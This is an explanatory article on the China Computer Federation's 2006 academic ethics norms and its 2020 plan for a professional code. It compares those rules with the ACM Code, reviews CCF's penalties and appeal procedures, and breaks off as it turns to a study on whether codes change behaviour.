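# The China Computer Federation's Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct

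## The China Computer Federation and how its ethics rules were made

The China Computer Federation (CCF, 中国计算机学会) is China's main society for people who work in computing. It dates from 1962, and its members work in research, teaching, software development, production and management. In 2006 CCF passed its first ethics rules, the Academic Ethics Norms (学术道德规范, the "2006 norms"), which govern research, publication and reviewing. In June 2020 it announced a committee to write a second set of rules, a code of professional ethics and conduct (the "professional code"), for the people and organisations that build computing products.

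### Size and elected bodies

CCF has grown quickly. In December 2019, half a year before the ethics decision, CCF (2019) counted 55,000 paid members, 36 technical committees and 30 chapters around the country. Its current English profile lists 100,000 paid members, 40 technical committees and 37 chapters. Its annual meeting, the China National Computer Congress (CNCC), drew more than 11,000 registrations in October 2026, according to *第二十三届中国计算机大会在成都开幕* (杨, 2026), a news report from the opening in Chengdu. CCF also runs a programming olympiad that 110,000 teenagers enter each year, and it publishes a list of recommended conferences and journals. It counts the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) among its close partners. ACM is a US-based international society whose own Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the "ACM Code") dates from 2018.

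CCF's highest authority is the Member Congress (会员代表大会), which serves a four-year term under CCF's charter, the *中国计算机学会章程*, which it passed on 29 October 2023. The Member Congress elects the president, the vice-presidents, the Board (理事会) and the supervisors who oversee the Board. The Board elects an Executive Board (常务理事会), at most a third of its own size, which does most of the Board's work between Board meetings. The Executive Board matters most for the ethics rules because it passed the 2006 norms and approved the heads of the new ethics committee in 2020.

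CCF describes itself as "truly governed by the membership", with open elections for all its boards. That is broadly fair, though some voters hold their seats by office or invitation. CCF's rules on choosing delegates, *中国计算机学会会员代表大会会员代表产生办法* (2023), provide three routes into the Member Congress. Ordinary members elect some of the delegates. People who served on the outgoing Executive Board, or as secretary-general or deputy, may also take a seat. The outgoing Executive Board can invite others of some standing, and an election committee vets everyone the members did not elect. Under its charter, CCF also accepts oversight from appointed supervisors (委派监事), but the charter does not state who appoints them.

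### How independent CCF is

CCF writes in the same English profile that it is "run independently with no funding from government". The charter puts political limits on that independence. Under Article 4, CCF upholds the overall leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, sets up a Party organisation and provides what that organisation needs for its activities. Under Article 5, it accepts guidance and supervision from the China Association for Science and Technology, its supervising authority, and from the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers social organisations. A change to the charter takes effect only once the Association has agreed to it and the Ministry has approved it. The president, vice-presidents and secretary-general must all adhere to the Party's line and policies. In Article 3, CCF takes Marxism-Leninism and Xi Jinping Thought as its guide, and also includes independence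 among the values it undertakes to promote.

The claim about money is harder to test. Article 45 lists government funding among the kinds of income that CCF may accept, alongside dues, donations and fees for services. That doesn't show that CCF takes any, and it may well rely on dues and congress fees. CCF may also evaluate projects on commission from government departments, and would presumably record the payment as service income. So the statement in the profile could be accurate even if CCF receives some government money.

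None of this gives the Party or a ministry an explicit vote on an ethics code. The charter leaves internal rules to the Board, or to the Executive Board when the Board is not in session. This charter dates from 2023, so the arrangements may have been different when CCF made its ethics decision in 2020.

### Academic ethics and professional ethics

Academic ethics is about honest research and publication. Typical questions are whether an author copied someone else's work, a scientist invented data, or a reviewer took a gift. Professional ethics is about what practitioners owe to the people who depend on their work. The groups that Loui and Miller (2007) name in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* are clients, employers, other professionals and the public.

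Those duties can conflict, as when an employer wants to release a product that its engineers think is unsafe. *软件工程伦理* ("software engineering ethics"), a textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press, puts the public first in such cases. It says the engineer should object, assess the risk and press the people in charge to take the moral concern into account. The chapter still gives considerable weight to loyalty to the employer, which includes keeping trade secrets and admitting early that a schedule will slip.

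The computer scientist Li Chao (李超) teaches a case at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that shows how much academic and professional ethics can differ. On 26 October 1992 the London ambulance service switched on a computerized dispatch system. The system sent more than one ambulance to the same call, sent others from far away, lost records of calls and crashed. 李 (2022), in *专业责任* ("professional responsibility"), lists what investigators found. The schedule was impossible. The purchasing rules emphasized price and neglected quality, and the contract went to a small software company without the necessary experience. Staff training was incomplete, and nobody had tested the whole system before it went live. Any of these failures could have caused deaths, but a code of academic ethics would not cover them because none involves plagiarism or faked data. Li adopts the view of Donald Gotterbarn, a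 writer on computing ethics, that practitioners owe a heightened degree of care to everyone their products affect.

The two fields overlap. A tester who hides a defect commits much the same wrong as a scientist who hides a result, but the tester harms users, who cannot take their complaints to a journal editor.

The 2006 norms left a large gap for CCF because they apply to people "engaged in academic activities" (从事学术活动), while the society's members also include people who develop, manufacture, manage and maintain systems for a living. A member who skipped the tests and shipped a dangerous product would not have broken any of these norms.

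### From the 2006 norms to the 2020 decision

CCF's eighth Executive Board passed the *中国计算机学会学术道德规范* (2006) on 3 June 2006. The document's ten articles deal with matters such as plagiarism, invented data, fair reviewing and double submission.

The Executive Board passed the norms provisionally. Article 9 sets a two-year trial period and requires a vote of the Member Congress for the norms to take formal effect. The note at the end of the published text records only the Executive Board's vote, so the formal standing of the norms after 2008 is uncertain, although CCF has kept them online.

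In June 2020, fourteen years after that vote, CCF (2020) announced a Committee on Professional and Academic Ethics (职业伦理和学术道德委员会, the "ethics committee"). CCF argued that a society whose members mainly work in computing "should formulate corresponding norms and codes of conduct" and should require members and practitioners in the field to follow them. The code would express CCF's values and be consistent with "the universal value orientation of human beings".

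CCF offered little other argument for the code. It cited no scandal, new law or particular technology, and it did not explain what had changed since 2006. It presented a professional code as something that a computing society ought to have. CCF appealed to universal values, but its 2023 charter also commits it to practising the "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观), a specifically Chinese formula. The two need not conflict, but anyone drafting a code for CCF would have to decide how to fit both into one text.

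The committee's mandate was to study codes of conduct in computing and related fields, propose rules, and then put them into writing. The rules were to address both individual practitioners and organisations, by which CCF meant research and development institutions and product suppliers. CCF would publish the rules only after its Board had approved them.

A draft from the ethics committee has no standing as a professional code until the Board votes for it. CCF set no deadline for the draft or the vote. It also did not mention a vote by the Member Congress, which Article 9 of the 2006 norms requires, so the professional code could take effect in fewer steps than those norms.

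CCF wanted people from research and technological development to sit on the committee with people who work on ethics, and it chose a chair from each group. The Executive Board approved both appointments in June 2020.

Chen Daoxu, the co-chair from computing, is a professor at Nanjing University with almost 40 years of research and teaching experience. He had headed the university's computer science department and its software college. He had also led CCF's working committee on education and represented the society in building China's system for accrediting engineering degrees. That work was good preparation for writing a code, since accreditation also involves getting independent institutions to meet a common written standard.

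Wang Guoyu, the co-chair from philosophy, is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, where she directs one research centre on the ethics of the life sciences and medicine and another on the ethics and governance of science and technology. She had led national research projects on the ethics of high technology and of precision medicine. She also sat on the advisory committee of Shanghai's experimental zone for artificial intelligence. This is the only mention of AI in CCF's account of the committee she co-chaired and its leaders.

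Both chairs are career academics, which is a little odd for a code aimed partly at companies. CCF named nobody from industry in the notice, but it did not list the ordinary members, some of whom may have come from industry.

### Whether CCF adopted the professional code

Searches in Chinese and English found no adopted text, exact title or adoption date for the professional code. They did not cover CCF's Chinese-language index of rules or the session records of CNCC, the most likely places to find this information. It is unclear whether CCF has adopted the code, and the evidence is indirect.

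The ethics committee existed by autumn 2022, two years after the announcement. *课程介绍*, the introduction to Li Chao's computer ethics course that term, lists "standing member" (常务委员) of the committee among Li's positions (李, 2022), so the committee had members and some internal structure. This does not establish whether it had a draft or had sent one to the Board.

Li's teaching faintly suggests that it had not. 李 (2022), *指导框架* ("guiding frameworks"), is a lecture on ethical guidelines for computing from the same course. Li draws on the software engineering code of ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another international body, and on an older American list of ten commandments for computer users, but on no CCF code. As a standing member of the committee, Li would have had good reason to show students a finished Chinese code. But the lecture is about why no set of principles is ever complete,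 and it doesn't survey the codes in force. It also can't show whether a code has been finished since 2022.

The ethics committee is also missing from CCF's *17 Working Committees and their functions*, an English list in which complaints about members' academic ethics go to the Committee on Academic Affairs. The omission may be innocent. Only 16 committees appear under the heading, so the list may be missing one. CCF may not class the ethics committee as a working committee. CCF's English pages also go out of date, and its profile still puts attendance at CNCC at "more than 7000". Even if CCF has closed the committee, it may have done so because the committee had finished its work.

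A catalogue of computing codes, last updated in April 2026, has no CCF entry either. It covers societies from Brazil to Zimbabwe, but its only Chinese-language entry is a translation of the ACM Code. The omission may mean only that the compiler didn't look at Chinese societies.

CCF's own news is no more conclusive. The latest items in the English news list of CCF (2026), which include meetings with ACM and the IEEE Computer Society in October 2026, don't mention a code. But they go back only to November 2025, so they wouldn't show an adoption in, say, 2023. CCF (2025) announced in May 2025 that a new *Computing Magazine* would carry the academic articles of its old magazine, CCCF (中国计算机学会通讯), while the society's news would go into a printed *CCF Newsletter*. CCF treats the newsletter as an internal publication and sends it to members, so an adoption notice printed there could easily be missing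 from the open web.

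## What the rules require, compared with the ACM Code

Without the text of the professional code, this comparison has to rely on the duties in the 2006 norms and the few aims that CCF stated in 2020. The 2006 norms are a short set of rules for people who write and review research, while the ACM Code covers all of a computing professional's work. If the norms omit a duty, that isn't evidence that the professional code omits it too, and the code may well include it.

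ACM (2018) has 25 principles in four parts. The first part has seven general ethical principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The second has nine professional responsibilities, including competence, review and security. The third has seven principles for leaders, including anyone with influence, teaching duties or managerial duties in an organisation. The fourth has two principles about complying with the Code. Each principle comes with a few paragraphs of guidance. ACM calls the Code a basis for ethical decisions and "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". It expects professionals to weigh several principles together and to treat the public good as paramount.

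Unlike the ACM Code, Articles 3 to 7 of CCF's norms mostly forbid or require particular acts, so an editor can usually tell whether someone has broken them.

| Duty | CCF's 2006 norms | ACM Code |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | No clause | Serve society and human well-being (1.1) |
| Avoiding harm | No clause | Justify and minimize harm; report risks (1.2) |
| Honesty | No invented or altered data (Art. 4); a truthful academic record (Art. 5) | Disclose limitations and problems; no false claims or bribes (1.3) |
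| Fairness | Impartial evaluation; no gifts of money (Arts. 5 and 6) | No discrimination or harassment (1.4) |
| Privacy | No clause | Collect as little personal data as necessary (1.6) |
| Respect for others' work | No plagiarism; name all sources (Art. 3) | Credit creators; respect copyrights, patents and licences (1.5) |
| Competence | Know the material before judging it (Art. 5) | Keep skills current and work within them (2.2, 2.6) |

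### Social responsibility and harm

The 2006 norms contain no general duty to avoid harming the public or to serve society. CCF states in Article 1 that the norms are meant to honour the scientific spirit, uphold academic ethics, keep academic conduct and discipline in order, and encourage innovation in research. These aims all concern research itself. An author could publish an honest, properly cited paper on how to break into hospital equipment without breaching the norms.

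CCF's charter comes a little closer. In Article 3, CCF commits to bringing computing professionals together and contributing to social development and economic construction. But that is a purpose of the society, and it gives members no guidance on handling an unsafe product.

The ACM Code puts duties to society first. Under principle 1.1, professionals should use their skills to benefit society and the environment, promote human rights and protect each person's autonomy. They should give priority to the less advantaged when the interests of different groups conflict. Leaders also have a duty under principle 3.1 to consider the public good at every stage of a system's life, from research to disposal.

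ACM's Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", is more detailed. It defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, and gives examples that include physical and mental injury, the disclosure of information, and damage to property, reputation or the environment.

Professionals who cause harm unintentionally must undo or mitigate it as far as they can, while those who intentionally build harm into a system must make sure the harm is ethically justified. In both cases, they must minimize all harm. To reduce the risk of indirect or unintended harm, professionals should also follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to.

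Under the same principle, a professional who sees signs that a system might cause harm must report them, and may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do nothing. ACM adds that careless reports can themselves do damage, so the professional should assess the situation before reporting.

ACM illustrates intentional harm with a fictional web host, Rogue Services, that refuses to remove spammers and malware from its servers. Security companies and government organisations respond by writing a worm to destroy the malicious services. ACM finds the worm consistent with the Code because the services are clearly harmful and other approaches have failed. But its developers must confine it to Rogue's systems and take precautions to protect the data of Rogue's honest customers. The CCF's 2006 norms contain nothing that would help a member facing the same decision.

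### The dispute over best practice and weapons

In the year ACM adopted Principle 1.2, Becker (2018) criticized it in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, arguing that late changes had weakened the Code "beyond the point of usefulness". Becker mostly quoted the third draft, and the final wording differs on some of the disputed points.

Becker considered best practice a low standard because accepted practices had not prevented the harm that computing had already done, and pointed to machine-learning systems that reinforce gender inequality and racial bias. Becker wanted ACM to commit professionals to questioning and improving accepted practice.

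The third draft required professionals to follow best practices, with no exceptions. The final Code allows an exception for a compelling ethical reason. This answers part of the complaint, because an engineer who thinks the usual method is unsafe may depart from it. Principle 1.2 still doesn't require anyone to look for a better method. Principle 3.7 comes closer, by requiring professionals to see that someone develops a proper standard of care where a system has become part of society's infrastructure and no such standard exists.

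The other main complaint was about weapons. ACM had added the passage on intentional harm in the third draft, and a footnote explained that the Code did not prohibit defence industry work. Becker pointed out that the draft required people to minimize unintended harm but not intended harm. A team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb would have had no duty under this principle to choose the less deadly one.

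Becker also objected that the people who cause the harm could decide for themselves that it was justified. Medical and social researchers, by contrast, need approval from an independent board before they run risky experiments on people. This objection seems the stronger one, and it applies to the final text too, since ACM does not require anyone outside the project to agree.

ACM had given its reasons before Becker's paper appeared. In a Communications of the ACM article about the second draft, its task force argued that causing harm is sometimes not unethical, as in self-defence or a just war. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, published in the same magazine in January 2018, the task force said it made the next change because some people had thought the principle inconsistent with military and police work.

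According to Becker, some of the drafters also responded directly to the criticism, arguing that the Code needed to cover military personnel. Becker replied that military personnel are not part of the arms industry. Becker sent ACM's ethics team a detailed argument in July 2018, but the team did not respond.

ACM fixed the problem of the two bombs in the final Code, which tells professionals to minimize all harm, intended or not. Becker noted that the change followed a Twitter thread criticising the draft, but could not say what had caused it. It is unclear whether the thread preceded the Code's adoption by ACM's Council on 22 June 2018, because Becker dates the thread to June in one part of the paper and July in another. Kreps (2021), in *IFIP Code of Ethics*, credits debate on Twitter, Reddit and other platforms with improving the harm clause, without naming Becker or anyone else.

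ACM has since applied the Code to weapons work in a *Case Study* about a hypothetical defence contractor that specialises in autonomous vehicles and begins adding automated weapons to them. CCF's 2006 norms have no clause on weapons or military research.

### Honesty and fairness

The CCF code covers honesty in much more detail. Under Article 4, authors must not deliberately invent or alter results, experimental data or cited material to reach the scientific conclusion they want. Article 5 also requires people to report their academic history and achievements truthfully on official forms.

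Article 4 includes a motive, which narrows what it covers. A student who invents measurements only to meet a deadline, and doesn't care how they come out, might argue that the article does not apply, though an editor probably wouldn't accept the excuse. Under ACM's principle 1.3, fabricating or falsifying data is a violation whatever the purpose.

Principle 1.3 also applies well beyond research. Professionals must tell the appropriate parties about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems. They must be honest about their qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest and keep their commitments. A supplier who hides a known fault in a system from a hospital would breach this principle.

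CCF and ACM mean rather different things by fairness. For CCF, it is impartial judgment of academic work. Article 5 requires people to evaluate work, including their own, objectively and accurately. Under Article 6, people taking part in recommendations, reviews and prizes within CCF must not accept gifts of money, inflate or belittle other people's results, or try to influence the outcome by improper means.

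The ACM Code partly overlaps with these rules, since it bans bribes (principle 1.3) and calls for constructive reviews (principle 2.4). But its fairness principle, 1.4, is mainly about discrimination. It lists 13 grounds, among them race, religion, disability, gender identity and trade-union membership, and treats harassment as a form of discrimination. Under the same principle, a product may be unfair to people who cannot use it because it was not designed to be accessible. A CCF reviewer who marked down a paper because of the author's ethnicity would presumably breach Articles 5 and 6, since that judgment would not be objective. Those articles would not apply to a company that rejected a job applicant for the same reason.

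Under Article 7, once a CCF conference has accepted a paper, an author or a representative must attend and present it as the conference requires. Authors must also not submit the same paper to two places. The ACM Code has no close equivalent, and its nearest provision is the general duty to honour commitments.

### Respect for others' work

Article 3 is the most specific of CCF's rules. Researchers must respect other people's intellectual property and not copy their work, published or unpublished. Nor may they take others' ideas or academic views, even in different words. They must name the source of any result they use, and if they found it quoted in someone else's work, they must say so. Borrowed passages may not make up the main part or a substantial part of the new work.

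ACM's principle 1.5 is less exact about citation but covers more kinds of property. Professionals should credit the creators of ideas, inventions and other work, and respect copyrights, patents, trade secrets and licence agreements. Unlike Article 3, the principle also limits ownership by allowing some exceptions to a creator's control where the public good requires them. Professionals should not oppose reasonable uses of their own work, and the principle describes free and open-source software favourably. This is probably more useful than a rule about quotations for a programmer who reuses other people's code every day.

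CCF's code may be more useful to researchers than the ACM Code. *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* (2019), which compares several societies' codes, finds that the ACM Code touches on every ethical issue the paper considers, but is less helpful on scientific honesty and the integrity of data and methods than the American Statistical Association's guidelines. Articles 3 to 5 of CCF's code address that kind of honesty, though they are brief and offer little advice on method.

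A single code can cover both professional and academic ethics. According to the same comparison, the German Informatics Society's code has 12 very short sections, including two on teaching and research and three on computer scientists' responsibilities to society. CCF made its ethics committee responsible for both fields, so it could take a similar approach, but it has not said whether the professional code will incorporate the 2006 norms or leave them as a separate document.

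### Privacy and competence

Articles 3 to 7 have no clause on personal data. The closest clause bans copying unpublished work, which gives some protection to manuscripts under review. Principle 1.7 of the ACM Code, on confidentiality, also mentions pre-publication articles, along with client data and trade secrets.

ACM's principle 1.6, on privacy, says that professionals should collect only the minimum personal information a system needs, set periods for keeping and deleting it, and protect it from unauthorised access. People should be able to find out what data a system collects about them, give informed consent, and review, correct or delete their own records. Professionals should not use data gathered for one purpose for another without the person's consent.

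Another fictional case from ACM shows how far this differs from academic ethics. A medical researcher, Quinn, builds a tool that links anonymous genetic tests, anonymous diagnoses and public social network posts. An ethics board has approved the study. Quinn finds a bug and suggests publishing the source code so others can check it, which most scientists would regard as good practice. ACM warns that releasing the code could help people identify patients, and advises Quinn to return to the board first and consider sharing the code under restrictions. Quinn has not faked or copied anything, so would not be in breach of CCF's Articles 3 and 4.

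The CCF code only partly covers competence. Article 5 requires people to fully understand the material and data before they evaluate a piece of work. The ACM Code goes further. Under principle 2.2, professionals should keep their technical knowledge up to date and develop skills in communication and in recognising ethical problems. Under principle 2.6, if they find that they lack the expertise for a task, they must immediately tell the employer or client, who may then give them time to learn, find someone else or drop the task. Such a rule would have required the small company that took on London's ambulance dispatch system to disclose that it lacked the necessary experience.

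### How each society treats the law

CCF and ACM differ most clearly over law, although part of the difference comes from whom their rules address. In Article 3 of its charter, CCF commits itself as an organisation to obey the constitution, laws, regulations and state policy, and to promote patriotism. Its rules on hosting and joining events (CCF, 2020) also require all the activities it hosts or takes part in to follow national law, and CCF accepts political, legal and economic responsibility for the events it hosts.

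Article 12 of the charter, which lists members' duties, has no separate item on obeying the law or state policy. Members must comply with the charter, carry out CCF's resolutions, pay their dues and help the society in various ways. The promise in Article 3 is more naturally read as governing the society's own conduct, with members' working lives left to the law itself, though one could argue that the duty to comply with the charter extends that promise to members.

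The 2006 norms put one legal duty directly on individuals, who must strictly observe China's Copyright Law when they engage in academic activities. CCF provides no exception on ethical grounds.

ACM's principle 2.3 requires individual professionals to follow the rules that apply to their work, including local, national and international law and their employer's policies, "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". A rule may be unethical if it has an inadequate moral basis or causes recognizable harm. Professionals should challenge such a rule and consider using existing channels before they break it. Anyone who breaks it must consider the possible consequences and accept responsibility.

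This permission is narrow and offers no protection in court, but it leaves the final decision to the individual's conscience. Elsewhere in the ACM Code, principle 2.8 similarly allows a professional to enter a computer system without authorisation if they have a compelling belief that this serves the public good.

Becker even argued that the Code's principle 1.2 was an unethical rule that members ought to challenge under principle 2.3. This argument is strained, since principle 1.2 permits some intentional harm but never requires it.

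CCF's charter and 2006 norms contain no comparable provision. Article 11 of the charter gives members the right to criticise and supervise the society's work, but that right doesn't extend to laws or an employer's instructions. CCF has no published rule on what a member should do when the law and ethics conflict, including any rule against conscientious refusal.

### The IFIP code and possible borrowing

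CCF could have modelled its code on one that the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a worldwide federation of computing societies, adapted from ACM's. IFIP adopted that code on 24 September 2020, three months after CCF announced its ethics committee. Kreps, who led the group that prepared the code, reports that the group wrote a new prologue and consulted member societies during 2020.

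The principles are nearly identical to ACM's. One difference is in the harm clause, where IFIP kept the older wording that requires people who cause harm intentionally to justify it and to minimize unintended harm. IFIP's code therefore still has the gap that Becker found in the draft and that ACM had closed two years earlier.

IFIP does not expect its code to replace national ones, which may reflect local culture. A society may adopt it outright, use it alongside its own code, borrow parts of it or just refer to it. IFIP maintains that computing professionals share values across cultures, and Kreps quotes the head of the Finnish society, whose ethics group judged the code "culture independent". A Finnish group's judgment is weak evidence that the code would suit China. IFIP kept principle 2.3 in full, so a society that adopted the code outright would tell its members that they may sometimes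 break the law. That does not strictly conflict with CCF's own promise to follow state policy, but CCF might find it awkward.

There is no direct evidence that CCF drew on either code. CCF mentioned neither ACM nor IFIP when it set out its aims in 2020. Its appeal to universal human values resembles IFIP's language about shared values, but the phrase is too general to show borrowing. Kreps lists ACM China among the groups that helped revise the ACM Code and says that people from China took part. CCF is not on the list, though some of its members may have contributed as individuals.

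If CCF's professional code is found, it should be fairly easy to tell whether it closely adapts ACM's. For example, the code of South Africa's IITPSA (2021) opens with "General Ethical Principles", the heading of the ACM Code's first part. ACM allows free republication only if the text is unchanged and includes the copyright notice, so CCF would presumably need permission to publish an adapted version. It would probably also have to print a credit to ACM, as IFIP did in its version.

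## Who is bound and what happens after a breach

The 2006 norms bind many people who have never joined CCF. Article 2 applies them to members, bodies directly under the society, institutions that have signed contracts with it, and every person or institution that takes part in its academic activities or publishes work there. A foreign student presenting a paper at a CCF conference therefore has to follow the same rules as a CCF fellow.

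### The penalties in Article 8

Article 8 requires CCF to publish what happened in any breach and who committed it, on its website and in its periodicals. CCF then adds a penalty "as circumstances warrant" (视情况).

| Breach | Penalty besides public naming |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism (Art. 3) or fabrication (Art. 4) | Loss of membership, no joining or rejoining for two years, and no papers in CCF venues for four years |
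| Unfair evaluation or a false academic record (Art. 5); gifts or improper influence in reviews and prizes (Art. 6) | A warning, or in worse cases the loss of CCF awards and honours |
| Missing a conference talk or submitting a paper twice, without good reason (Art. 7) | No papers in CCF venues for four years |

The penalties are uneven. A reviewer who takes money can still publish with CCF, while an author who skips a talk without good reason cannot publish with it for four years.

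Losing membership does little harm in itself. Membership costs 360 yuan a year, or 50 for students, and an expelled member mainly loses discounts and a vote. The publishing ban would hurt a researcher more, since four years covers most of a doctorate. It applies to conferences that CCF hosts, to its journals and to its technical committees' conferences. The ban presumably doesn't cover events that CCF merely supports, because CCF's 2020 rules on events define "hosting" as owning the event and "supporting" as only lending the society's name. It is less clear whether the ban covers jointly hosted conferences, because CCF owns only a share of them.

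### Whether the norms outlived their trial

The two-year trial period set by Article 9 ended in June 2008. The Member Congress, which had to approve the norms before they could formally take effect, met on 19 April 2008 and revised CCF's rules on membership and on the Board. A few web searches found no sign that it also confirmed the norms, then or later, but records from 2008 may not be online.

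The doubt matters less for members than for non-members. In 2015 the Member Congress, CCF's highest body, passed revised membership regulations (*中国计算机学会会员条例*). Article 21 lets CCF punish members who seriously violate "academic ethics norms" (学术道德规范). The phrase may refer to the 2006 document or to academic ethics in general, but on either reading the Congress has authorized CCF to expel a member for faking data. CCF has no such authorization to penalize non-members, although a conference can presumably decline anyone's papers.

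### From complaint to penalty

Suppose a member invents measurements to make an algorithm look faster and publishes the result at a CCF conference. Going by CCF's English list of committees, a suspicious reader would complain to the Committee on Academic Affairs. The norms don't specify who receives complaints, what a complaint must contain, whether it may be anonymous or how old the offence may be. The ethics committee may have taken over handling complaints since 2020, as its full name suggests, but there is no evidence either way.

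The largest gap in the rules is in how to establish the facts of an alleged breach. The norms do not provide for an investigator, a standard of proof or a hearing for the accused. Without a hearing, it would be hard to establish the motive that Article 4 requires.

Under the 2015 regulations, a membership qualification committee (会员资格审查委员会) proposes either a warning or expulsion, depending on how serious the offence is. The 2006 norms list no warning for fabrication, so the two sets of rules could lead to different penalties in a minor case of fabrication.

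Under CCF's 2023 charter, expulsion also requires a vote of the Board or the Executive Board. Two-thirds of the body must attend and two-thirds of those present must agree, so four-ninths of the Executive Board could be enough to expel a member. The charter allows expulsion only for serious violations of the charter itself. To expel a member for faking data, CCF would probably have to argue that doing so breaks the member's duty under the charter to carry out the society's resolutions.

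A penalized member can appeal to the Executive Board, which makes the final ruling. The Board may order an internal investigation, and the investigators then have 60 days to finish and recommend an outcome. This is the only investigation that the 2015 regulations mention, and it comes after the penalty. The regulations set no deadline for appealing and do not specify whether the penalty takes effect while an appeal is pending.

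A worse problem arises if the Executive Board itself voted for the expulsion, as the 2023 charter allows, because the member would then be appealing to the body that had just decided the case. CCF may have fixed this in a later version of the regulations.

If the appeal failed, CCF would publish the member's name and apply the two bans. The norms do not specify when the bans start, what happens to innocent co-authors, or whether CCF retracts the paper.

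The norms would let the member apply to rejoin after two years. But Article 9 of the 2015 regulations excludes anyone who has ever seriously violated academic or professional ethics. The regulations are newer and come from a higher body, so they would probably prevail, in which case a serious offender could never return.

### Fellows, board members and prizewinners

Fellows hold CCF's highest grade of membership. Under the *中国计算机学会会士条例*, the rules on fellows, a separate fellows' committee investigates complaints about them and decides the penalty. But the penalties in those rules deal only with cheating in the selection of fellows. A nominee who tries to influence the vote, for example, loses the candidacy and cannot be nominated again for three years. No clause provides for stripping a fellow of the title for fabricating research. CCF would presumably apply the rules for ordinary members,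 since fellows are members too.

Board members face an extra penalty and get a better appeal. Under the *中国计算机学会理事会条例* (revised in 2019), a board member who receives a "serious warning" (严重警告) or is expelled under the membership regulations also loses their seat, once the supervisors confirm it. The 2015 membership regulations include a warning but no "serious warning", so it is unclear whether a board member would lose their seat over an ordinary warning.

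A board member can appeal to the supervisors, who did not impose the original penalty, while an ordinary member has no comparable protection. Unless more than two-thirds of the supervisors want to uphold the penalty, the body that imposed it must reconsider, and its second decision is final. The charter provides for three to five supervisors, and if there are three, one dissenter is enough to send the case back.

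CCF's prizes have their own rules, the *奖励条例*, last amended in June 2020. The awards committee must look into complaints from members and the public and reply to them. If someone won a prize with plagiarised work, the committee can revoke it with the president's approval and recover the prize money. If anyone lobbies the judges on a candidate's behalf, that candidate can't compete for any CCF award, or for promotion to a higher grade of membership, for three years. CCF announces all these penalties to its members.

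### Penalties for breaking the professional code

It is unknown whether the professional code has an enforcement clause. CCF mentioned no penalties when it set out its plans for the code in 2020.

CCF may not need new penalties for its members, because the 2015 regulations already allow a warning or expulsion for violating professional ethics (违背职业道德). Those regulations predate CCF's ethics committee by five years, so CCF could expel a member for breaching professional ethics when it apparently had no written account of what professional ethics required. That seems unfair to the accused, and it is a better argument for writing a code than any CCF gave in 2020.

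CCF can't expel practitioners or companies that never joined. It could publish the name of a software supplier that isn't a member, as the 2006 norms allow, but it might hesitate to name a large company without a formal investigation procedure.

### How ACM enforces its rules

Article 8 requires CCF to name offenders publicly, but a few web searches found no case where it had done so. CCF may have printed the names only in its periodicals, dealt with offenders quietly, or received few serious complaints.

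ACM usually keeps names confidential but publishes far more about its cases. According to Communications of the ACM, ACM's Publications Board handles complaints about papers and reviewing, while its Committee on Professional Ethics handles complaints under the ACM Code and the anti-harassment policy. The procedure for Code complaints covers only members of ACM and its special interest groups. ACM asks complainants to identify the provision that the person broke.

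The figures in ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* cover only publication complaints. ACM received 376 of them in fiscal years 2017 to 2025, and the annual number rose from 15 to 82. It dismissed 95 without a full investigation, usually because they were outside its remit or lacked evidence. It resolved 183 and found a violation in 115 of those, after an average of 7.7 months. The other 98 were still open. Of the 82 complaints in 2025, 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism, and only three were about falsified research or similar misconduct.

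ACM also publishes anonymous summaries, which show how its penalties vary with the offence. Authors who sent nearly identical papers to two venues could not contribute to ACM venues for a year. Someone who repeatedly took papers they had reviewed and submitted them as their own work got a five-year ban, and a conference organiser got 25 years for manipulating citations in more than 100 papers. CCF's norms prescribe four years for every offence that carries a publishing ban, including duplicate submission, with no increase for repeat offenders.

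In another case, students used generative tools to write a list of citations without checking that the works were real. ACM barred their professor for a year for failing to supervise them. CCF would struggle to punish that professor under Article 4, because the professor had not deliberately invented anything.

ACM's most detailed public case concerns Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ACM and the engineering society IEEE received complaints about two conferences on computer architecture. In early 2020 they convened a joint committee, and professional investigators examined the evidence and found that Li had repeatedly given a student the names and scores of the people reviewing the student's paper. Li also had the student draft favourable comments, which reviewers then posted.

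The joint committee filed a complaint under the ACM Code. The Committee on Professional Ethics reviewed the evidence and recommended expelling Li, and ACM's Council voted unanimously to do so on 11 June 2021. ACM also banned Li from its publications until 2036. The ethics committee normally can't comment publicly on cases, but the Council directed it to comment on this one. Under CCF's norms, corrupt reviewing alone would have brought a warning or the loss of awards, although the 2015 regulations would probably have allowed expulsion.

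People whom ACM punishes have 30 days to appeal against both the finding and the sanction, and they must offer new material or substantive information that could change the outcome. In publication cases the complainant can also appeal, under rules that ACM (2025) updated in April 2025. A separate appeals committee decides. This appeals process is clearly better than CCF's procedure for ordinary members.

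### What a voluntary society can impose

Both societies can take away only what they control, mainly membership, honours and access to their own venues. Neither lists a fine or a ban on working in computing among its penalties. Apart from public naming, CCF's penalties would barely affect an engineer who never publishes, though a professional code is meant for such people.

State bodies can do more. The 国家自然科学基金委员会 (2025), China's state science fund, permanently barred one reviewer from reviewing or applying for its grants and published the reviewer's name. The *科研失信行为调查处理规则* (2022), national rules on research misconduct from 22 official bodies, also cover faked data. One of the 22 is the China Association for Science and Technology, CCF's supervising authority. Its own ethics norms, the *科技工作者科学道德规范（试行）* (2007), apply to members of all its national societies. A CCF member who invents data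 could therefore face an official investigation whatever CCF decides.

### Whether codes change what people do

Few people face penalties, so a code has to work mainly by influencing decisions before anyone complains. The evidence that codes do this is mixed. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM Code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, each with at least five years' experience.

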